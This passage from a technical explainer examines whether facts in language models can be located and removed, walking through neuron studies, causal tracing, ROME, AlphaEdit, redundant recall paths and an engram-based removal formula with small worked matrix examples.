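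However, a compact description does not guarantee that a concept can be removed without damaging others. If a developer erases everything along the influenza arrow, the reading for Obama drops from 1 to 0.75 because the two arrows overlap. Overlapping keys caused the same kind of damage in the earlier calculation.

### Most neurons may have one main job

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects.

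In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 percent of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure.

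Cammarata attributes the earlier pessimism partly to poor tools and partly to a misreading of how neurons develop. A neuron often starts with one pattern and grows to cover neighboring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron mixed unrelated things. The 90 percent figure comes from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump.

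The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token to only a few of its many small MLP networks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage of text.

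*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep its error within the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Most of these neurons probably have nothing to do with any particular fact, since predicting a word also requires grammar and context. But given these figures, we can't easily assume that larger models will concentrate each prediction in a handful of neurons.

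In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the running representation. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

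One of their examples shows how both findings can be true. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" in response to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Because this one function supports at least two unrelated facts, a developer who deleted the neuron to remove knowledge of the hacking tool would also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible.

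Neurons that each represent one broad property can also store far more facts than there are neurons. A hundred such neurons form about 75 million different groups of five, and each group could pick out a different fact. Each neuron would belong to millions of these groups without mixing unrelated concepts, so the facts would have a distributed code even with no superposition among the neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running representation, where there is more need for compression. She does not expect it in the MLP neurons, where interference between features would add too much noise. If so, two facts could depend on separate neurons and still interfere when those neurons write their results to the running representation.

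The newer findings make it easier for developers to see which neurons contribute to a piece of knowledge and what each one does, but they do not make those neurons safe to delete. A neuron that represents only how viruses enter cells would be clean by Cammarata's standard, yet the model would need it both to explain a vaccine and to explain how to make a virus more infectious.

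## Locating a fact by causal tracing and rewriting it

The experiments on single neurons changed a model's activations but not its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used activations to find where a model recalls a fact, then changed the weights there so that the model gave a different answer. Their success made the localized view of facts popular.

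### Three runs of one sentence

Most of the work used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers. Meng and colleagues chose 1,000 facts that it could complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", followed by "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on each sentence in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the experimenters save all its activations.
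2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the codes for the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model loses much of the information about what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset the running representation at one token and one layer to its saved value. The later layers continue from there.

Comparing the probability P of the right answer across these runs gives two measures:

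total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. As expected, restoring the running representation just before the answer recovered much of this loss. More surprisingly, so did restoring it in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. This is the first position where the model can use the whole name, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single running representation recovered 8.7 points, almost half the total.

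The running representation at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result does not show which layer supplied the information. To find out, the team restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. Restoring one layer's output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Ten layers is about a fifth of the network, so tracing found a broad band of layers rather than a compact site.

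In a further test, the team restored the running representation in a low layer but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The restoration lost its effect, which suggests that the effect depends on the MLP layers that follow. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values made no similar difference.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers respond to the subject by adding what the model has stored about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a fact would have a real location, but that location would be arbitrary, like the cells that happen to store a mouse's memory.

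*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token mediate recall in models that fill in masked tokens, as they do in models that generate text from left to right.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Causal tracing changes only activations, so Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether the weights of a middle layer can hold a fact. ROME changes one matrix, W, which turns a layer's neuron activations into the layer's output. The key k is now the whole list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, so a single key can involve every neuron in the layer. The layer's output for that subject is Wk.

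To get the key k, ROME averages the activations over short random texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for an output v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". Finally, it chooses a new matrix W′ that maps k to v and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Let the columns of K be the existing keys and those of V their values, and write C = KKᵀ. If W is the best least-squares fit to the existing pairs, then

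WC = VKᵀ

Requiring W′k = v adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the edit:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting this into W′k = v gives Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The added term is one column multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

A layer with two neurons shows how this edit affects other knowledge. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so every key initially returns itself. We want the key k = (1,1) to return v = (3,1) instead. Then v − Wk = (2,0) and kᵀk = 2, so Λ = (1,0) and the new matrix W′ has rows (2,1) and (0,1).

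| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the edited key | (1,1) | (3,1) |
| (1,−1), at right angles to it | (1,−1) | (1,−1) |
| (1,0), overlapping with it | (1,0) | (2,0) |

The edit works perfectly for its target and leaves the key at right angles untouched, but it doubles the output for (1,0), which nobody meant to change. For any other key q, the output shifts by

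(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k · q) / (C⁻¹k · k)

As with deletion, the damage comes from overlapping keys, so a test on unrelated facts could miss it, as a test on (1,−1) would here.

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, moves damage away from common keys. Suppose the key (1,0) occurs nine times as often as (0,1), so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The same edit then shifts the output for (1,0) by a tenth of v − Wk instead of half, and the output for (0,1) by nine tenths. The edit therefore does more damage to rarely used knowledge, which a developer may not think to test.

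To test ROME, the team built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. They counted an edit as successful if the false answer became more probable than the true one. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, making one edit at a time, ROME succeeded on 100.0 percent of the original prompts and 96.4 percent of reworded ones. On questions about similar subjects, the model preferred the right answer 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the false statements, but afterward the model preferred the right answer on only 40.4 percent of the questions about similar subjects. When the team edited the knowledge neurons selected by Dai and colleagues' method, they succeeded on only 28.7 percent of the original prompts, compared with 22.2 percent for the unedited model.

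ROME's edits also generalized best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. But they compared averages over many facts, which doesn't show that tracing finds the best layer to edit for each fact. In some model, layer 6 could be the best place to edit every fact, including facts whose traces peak at layer 18.

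### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the agreement fact by fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, an open 28-layer model, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers in groups of five, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

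If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with stronger tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, slightly negative rather than positive. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods normally work, yet edits within that range still changed them.

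Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success the choice of layer and the tracing effect each explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent, so the tracing effect added almost nothing once the layer was known.

Much of the variation behind the 94.7 percent figure probably comes from ROME's failures at layer 28, the last layer tested, which makes the figure less impressive. ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every other tested layer, so there was little variation there for tracing to predict. But the result also holds for a broader score that includes reworded prompts and damage to similar subjects. On that score, layer choice explained 62.0 percent of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 62.9 percent.

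Inserting a false answer might be the wrong task for the comparison, so the team tried four others. They also tested three more editing methods: MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers; fine-tuning one layer; and fine-tuning five adjacent layers.

| Goal of the edit | Variation explained by layer choice, using ROME | Most that tracing added with any of the four methods |
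|---|---|---|
| Make a false answer likely | 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Make the answer from the corrupted run likely | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Make the true answer unlikely | 85.7% | 0.3 points |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
| Make the true answer likely despite a noisy subject | 42.2% | 3.2 points |

The task in the third row is the closest to removal, and tracing hardly helped with it. Tracing helped most with the last task, which imitates causal tracing and has little practical use.

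The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. Most facts might be so spread out that any edit touches part of them, so they also looked separately at the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Even for these, adding the tracing effect explained only another 0.2 points of the variation in ROME's success.

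### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. A strong enough signal from one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. For example, if layers 16 to 20 together add 3 points to the score for "Seattle" and an edit at layer 6 adds 10 points to the score for "Paris", the model answers "Paris" even though the layers that favor "Seattle" are unchanged.

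This explanation fits ROME's success at almost every layer. If each fact were stored at one compact site and an edit had to reach that site, the choice of layer should matter much more. The explanation also fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact. However, being able to write a fact into a layer does not show that training stored the fact there.

Causal tracing may also be accurate and still be a poor guide to editing. It identifies the parts of a network that causally affect its recall of a fact, and these may not be the parts where an edit would change that fact effectively.

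Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at each location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that its location encodes the behavior. This weakens Meng and colleagues' use of ROME to confirm their traces, but it also means Hase's results cannot show that the traces were wrong.

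These explanations could all be true, and a model may also have several routes to the same answer. Hase and colleagues measured the new answer but did not check what remained of the old one, so their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. The experiments also do not show whether locating facts more accurately would help remove them.

### Facts that should change with the edit

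A person who learns that Britain has a new prime minister will also change their answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models do the same. Each question requires a chain of two to four facts, all of which GPT-J could recall before editing. At that point, it answered 40.5 percent of the questions correctly. After ROME changed one or more facts in each chain, the model recalled 88.3 percent of the edits but gave the newly correct answer to only 7.4 percent of the questions.

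Prompting the edited model to reason step by step raised this to 19.9 percent, perhaps because it could then state each fact before using it. That was still only about half the unedited model's score of 39.5 percent with the same kind of prompt.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. For example, editing who a model says someone's mother is should also change its answer about their siblings, but not about their profession. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. Average accuracy across models was 38 to 66 percent. Edits usually carried over to another name for the same subject, but much less reliably to facts that followed logically from the edit. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 percent for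 randomly chosen facts and 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects.

The models could often draw these inferences when Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The difficulty is therefore at least partly due to how ROME stores the fact, not just to the model's ability to reason.

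They also examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. In 20.5 to 27 percent of these failures, the model gave the same answer as before the edit. The model may have stored the implied fact separately, so this does not prove that the original fact survived. Either way, the effect on removal is similar, because someone could work out the original fact from the implied ones.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, traced part of the difficulty with such questions to the order of the layers. Suppose an edit makes GPT-J place the Burj Khalifa in Spain, and a user asks which country contains the world's tallest building. The model must identify the building before it can find the country, and it may do so only after the edited layer, too late to use the edit. Editing the second fact in a chain gave 3.9 percent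 accuracy at layer 5 and 10.0 percent at layer 20, while editing the first fact gave 28.3 percent at layer 5 and 3.3 percent at layer 20.

Writing the same fact into six layers raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. But the share of similar facts left intact fell from 76.3 to 17.0 percent, so six edits that each look precise can do severe damage when combined.

An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so an editor has to change the two separately.

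### Thousands of edits

Removing a dangerous subject would mean changing many facts, and the damage from overlapping keys adds up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by allowing changes only in directions that preserved facts do not use. They collected the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts as columns of a matrix K₀ and built a projection P that removes the directions those keys occupy. For an edit Δ, this gives

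(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the edit cannot change the output for any preserved key.

In the two-neuron example, protecting the key (1,0) leaves only the direction (0,1) free. If the edit must still turn (1,1) into (3,1), the new matrix has rows (1,2) and (0,1). The key (1,0) keeps its output, but the output for (1,−1), which the original edit did not change, becomes (−1,−1). Protecting both (1,0) and (1,−1) would leave no direction free. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but 100,000 keys leave few or no directions completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat directions that the keys barely use as free, which makes the guarantee approximate.

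AlphaEdit was still a large improvement. After 2,000 edits to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it succeeded on 98.9 percent of the edited facts, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT and 64.4 percent for ROME. But it did not fully protect facts about similar subjects, on which accuracy fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these main scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, success had fallen to about 49 percent in all four models, roughly the same as guessing between the two answers. GPT-J later recovered to 97.8 percent, which they could not explain, but two of the other models stayed below 50 percent. Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of when to refuse a request also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits,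 so a developer who edits out dangerous facts this way could weaken another safeguard. AlphaEdit also failed on the Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models, perhaps because their layers have a different design.

The reported scores can be too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that many earlier tests gave the model the correct beginning of an answer while scoring the rest, and cut off its output at the length of the right answer. If the target is "Horacio Coppola", the model gets credit for "Coppola" even if it would never have written "Horacio". When they let a Llama 2 model answer ordinary questions by itself, six editing methods averaged 38.5 percent success after a single edit, compared with about 96 percent in earlier work. ROME did better than most, with 58.5 percent. After 1,000 successive edits, average success across the tested methods was about 10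 percent.

The older methods still do poorly in more recent tests. *ALOE* (2026), which required the edited model to produce the exact answer, found that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their success on CounterFact after long series of edits to two Llama models.

### Overwriting an answer is not erasing it

Overwriting a fact changes the model's answer without necessarily erasing the information that would let it give the old one. ROME's equation guarantees only that one matrix will return a new output for one key. In the two-neuron example, the matrix no longer returns (1,1) for the edited key, so the old output is gone from that layer. But the edit does not change other layers, where the model may hold the same information or receive it through another key.

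The usual measure of success cannot detect such a remnant. If an edited model gives the new answer, "Paris", a probability of 0.5 and the original answer, "Seattle", 0.4, the edit is a complete success by CounterFact's measure. Hase and colleagues' erasure task is stricter because it directly lowers the probability of the true answer, but they did not follow it with a relearning test.

A remnant of the old knowledge may do little harm when a developer is correcting an outdated fact, as long as the model gives the new answer, but it is the main risk when the developer is trying to remove instructions for making a virus more dangerous.

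## Several routes to the same fact

Whether an edited model still holds the old fact depends partly on how many routes lead to it from the subject's name and whether those routes use separate copies of it.

### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the usual route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked attention between chosen positions, or switched off some layers, and measured what the model lost. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they described three stages:

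1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the end of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers brings the matching answer, "Apple", from the subject to the end of the prompt.

To check the first stage, they translated the running representation at the subject's name into its 50 most likely words. In the later layers, nearly half of these words were related to the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced that share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

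Attention may also store facts itself. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In about 30 percent of the cases where attention supplied GPT-2 XL's answer, the weights of a single head already linked the subject to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall depends more on early MLP layers in GPT-type models and more on attention in Qwen-type models.

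*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several kinds of component add to the final answer. When the language model Pythia-2.8B names the country the Colosseum is in, some attention heads read the subject and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read the relation and promote many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the end of the prompt promote countries in general.

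Suppose the subject heads give 3 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads give 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" wins with 5 points. Without the relation heads, "Italy" and "Rome" would tie. The model therefore needs these heads to answer correctly, although they hold no information about the Colosseum.

### When other components compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. A later attention layer often responded by promoting the right answer more strongly, and late MLP layers, which normally hold back the leading answer, held it back less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

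The compensating components might be backups that do little until something fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Removing the three main heads for this task changed Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

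Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose instead that the compensating components were active all along. They asked four models to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal from these neurons, λ, from its normal value of 1 through 0 to −1, where it was fully reversed. For most of the later components they tested, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

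contribution = own + γλ

A dormant backup should stay flat until the signal has weakened enough, then rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it pulls against the signal even in the undamaged model. Seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task were also counterweights.

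A counterweight can look like a backup even if it holds no copy of the fact. If a neuron adds 10 points to an answer's score and a counterweight subtracts 4, the net contribution is 6. Deleting the neuron leaves the counterweight with nothing to offset, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, as if a backup had repaired 40 percent of the damage. Deleting only the counterweight would raise the score by 4. These separate effects add up to a loss of 2, but deleting both components would lower the score by 6, three times as much. Gong's ratio of 1.9 therefore does not prove that the backup heads were dormant.

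### Two paths for Angela Merkel

These studies of self-repair mostly examined how a model assembles its answer at the end of the prompt. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the position of the name, and asked which layers have to process it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", their method works as follows:

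1. They freeze the running representation at Merkel's name after a chosen layer, by copying it into every later layer at that position. They look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". For this prompt, it is layer 9.
2. They run the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English", and save the activations at his name.
3. They feed the initial code for Merkel's name directly into a later layer, and give the skipped layers Gates's activations. If the model still answers "German", those layers did not need to process Merkel. A jump to layer 5 produced "English", but a jump to layer 4 worked.
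4. From there they again make the longest jump that works, which reaches layer 8, and continue until the name needs no more processing.

The layers that remain form the primary path. To find an alternative path, the researchers repeated the search but let it continue to the model's last layer. They tested each model on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
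|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the answer becomes available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

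A hybrid path joins the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. These hybrids sometimes work, which suggests that different sequences of layers can produce a similar internal representation of the name.

The path lengths count the initial code as a step, and the layer numbers start at 0. The average primary path in Llama therefore uses about 4.9 of the first 5.6 layers, and two-thirds of these paths skip no layers. "Non-contiguous" better describes Qwen's primary paths, which use about 7 of the first 9 layers, and the alternative paths in both models.

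Gates's activations might have distorted the search by pushing the model towards "English". To check this, Hochman and colleagues instead gave the skipped layers Merkel's own most recent representation. The primary paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended about four layers later in Llama and three layers later in Qwen. So the depth of an alternative path depends partly on the method, which also favors late layers because it always takes the longest jump.

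### Does a path show where the fact is stored?

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers. Their results show that several layers must process the name, but a layer can be necessary without storing any of the fact. They acknowledge that a layer on a path might retrieve information, prepare the representation for retrieval, or convert the result into a form that later layers can use. Suppose layer 2 recognizes Merkel, layer 6 supplies her language, and layer 8 converts it into a form that attention can use. All three layers would be on the path, but only layer 6 would store the fact.

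A layer might also be necessary because it corrects the one before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that neighboring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3. The effect occurs in ordinary runs and is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, where most of the layers on these paths are. If layer 4 adds something unhelpful and layer 5 removes it, a path that includes layer 4 will also need layer 5.

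The fact could even be stored outside the path. Freezing the name stops further processing only at that position, and every later layer still processes the rest of the prompt. The frozen representation might therefore only identify Merkel, while the weights of later attention heads like those Geva and colleagues found supply "German". Hochman and colleagues also gave the final representation of Merkel's name to all later layers while the earlier layers processed Gates. This failed to produce the right answer in 44.5 percent of Llama's primary paths and 56.1 percent of Qwen's. In those cases, the model also needed information from earlier stages of processing Merkel's name.

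The evidence for redundant copies has a similar gap, because an alternative path only has to differ from the primary path and may share a layer with it. If the primary path runs through layers 2, 6 and 8 and the alternative through layers 6, 11 and 14, both could depend on a single copy of the fact in layer 6. Alternative paths use deeper layers on average, but we can't tell from that average whether the two paths for a given fact share a layer.

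The search never goes back to try a shorter jump, so it could also have missed paths, and models may have more routes than the table suggests. But Hochman and colleagues do not know whether models use the alternative paths in ordinary runs or whether these are leftovers from training. Similarly, when researchers use light to trigger recall in mice, it is unclear whether ordinary recall uses the same brain regions.

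A model may need copies of the same fact at different depths to answer two-step questions, such as "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) points out that a transformer cannot send the boss's name back to an earlier layer, so later layers may need their own copy of the facts about friendships. This fits He and colleagues' success in writing one edit into several layers.

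### How a single neuron fits in

The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found are compatible with recall that needs several layers if, as they suggest, such a neuron only gives access to facts held elsewhere. The depths also match, since most entity cells were in layers 0 to 5 and Llama's primary paths end at layer 4.61 on average.

This account is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it within one model. Hochman and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-7B, where the evidence for entity cells is strongest. To look for signs that their own two models had explicitly identified the person, they inserted the name's representation into another prompt and checked whether the model wrote the full name. This worked at some point along only 12.9 percent of Llama's primary paths and 9.1 percent of Qwen's. The test may miss some forms of identification, or recall may not need a separate identification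 stage.

Some alternative paths to a fact bypass the early layers where entity cells are found. Yona and colleagues reversed the signal of Merkel's entity cell. Even if that prevents recall, silencing the cell might not, because later layers might still recognize Merkel from the initial code for her name.

### What would happen if one route were cut

The accounts predict different results when an experimenter removes one component, or stops certain layers from processing a name:

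| Account | What to remove | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One store, several processing stages | The store | The model loses the fact, however the question reaches it |
| Contributions that add up | One contribution | The answer weakens, and survives if its lead was large enough |
| Dormant backup | The main component, then the backup | Little change at first, then a large loss |
| Counterweight with no information of its own | The main component, then the counterweight | A smaller loss than expected, then little further change |
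| Separate copies on two paths | Processing of the name on the primary path | The answer survives through the other path |
| Entity cell as the only access point | The neuron | The model loses many facts about one entity together, but still stores them |

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, came close to such a test by disabling the route for one question format at a time. For each fact and format, such as an open question or multiple choice, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads whose removal made the model worse at answering about that fact in that format and affected little else. In one experiment, on countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing these components reduced accuracy in the targeted format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same facts in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no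 more than 8 percent.

When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Removing the components for other formats lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned than when it answered directly, which suggests that its reasoning used those routes.

The search rewarded sets of components that affected only one format, so it may exaggerate how separate the routes normally are. The removed components might also connect a question format to a store that all formats share. However, the team found related evidence without removing anything, by following OLMo-3-7B through training. When the model could already give a fact in one format, it still could not give it in another in 47.9 percent of the cases they could test, even though it could handle that other format for other facts.

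A model can also lose one route to a fact while keeping much of the fact itself. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements, and by the end the model could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier facts. The statements of those facts still kept about 69 percent of the log-probability they had gained in training. A developer who tests removal with only one kind of question could therefore conclude that a fact has been deleted when only one route to it is blocked.

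## Applying the engram criteria to a model's weights

The methods so far look for a fact in particular places, such as one neuron, one layer or a path through several layers. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead turns the four criteria for engram cells into equations. The method solves these equations for each weight matrix it edits, then subtracts the result from the weights.

### From four criteria to one formula

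Take one weight matrix in a network, and write W₀ for its weights before learning, W₁ for its weights afterwards, and ΔW = W₁ − W₀ for the change. The columns of X⁺ are the inputs that reach this matrix when the network processes the target, such as text about one person. The columns of X⁻ are its inputs from everything the network should keep, called the reference set. The engram W⁺ is an unknown matrix of the same size as W₁, and each criterion sets a condition on it:

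| Criterion | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | (W₀ + W⁺)X⁺ ≈ W₁X⁺ | Adding the engram to the old weights produces the learned response |
| Necessity | (W₁ − W⁺)X⁺ ≈ W₀X⁺ | Subtracting it from the new weights restores the old response |
| Specificity | W⁺X⁻ ≈ 0 | The engram does nothing on other inputs |
| Reactivation | Every comparison uses the matrix's own output | The engram must reproduce the internal state, not only the final answer |

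For a single matrix, the first two conditions, sufficiency and necessity, both simplify to W⁺X⁺ ≈ ΔWX⁺, so a matrix that meets one also meets the other. In mice, the two conditions need separate experiments, which can give conflicting results.

Kwon and colleagues look for the W⁺ with the smallest total error:

‖(W⁺ − ΔW)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖²

Here ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries. Setting the slope of this error to zero gives

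W⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻) = ΔWΣ⁺

They then treat the starting weights as zero, which replaces ΔW with the full trained weights W:

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ is X⁺ multiplied by its own transpose. This square table records how strongly each pair of input numbers is active together on the target, and Σ⁻ is the same table for the reference set. The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, which is roughly division for matrices and ignores any direction in which all the inputs are zero.

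Everything after W acts as a filter on the input. If the input were a single number, the filter would be the target's share of total activity, such as 0.9 if the target accounted for 90 percent. To remove the target, Kwon and colleagues replace W with W − αW⁺, where α sets the strength of the edit. The edit requires only one pass through the data to collect the tables, and no further training.

### Two examples with two numbers

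Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The target input is (1,1), and α is 1.

If the only other input is (1,0), then Σ⁺ has rows (1,1) and (1,1), Σ⁻ has rows (1,0) and (0,0), and the filter has rows (0,1) and (0,1). The filter's output depends only on the second number, where the target and (1,0) differ. It leaves the target unchanged and turns (1,0) into zero, so subtracting W⁺ removes the response to the target and preserves the response to (1,0).

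If the other inputs are (1,0) and (0,1), Σ⁻ is the identity matrix, and every entry of the filter is one third. It turns the target into (⅔,⅔) and each of the other inputs into (⅓,⅓). Subtracting W⁺ now leaves a third of the target in place and changes both of the other responses:

| Input | Before removal | After removal, with (1,0) as reference | After removal, with (1,0) and (0,1) as reference |
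|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the target | (1,1) | (0,0) | (⅓,⅓) |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) | (⅔,−⅓) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (−1,0) | (−⅓,⅔) |

This is the simplest form of overlap. The target is the sum of the two other inputs, so no matrix can give a nonzero output for the target and zero for both of the others. Raising α to 1.5 would remove the target completely, but the output for (1,0) would then be (½,−½), further from its original value.

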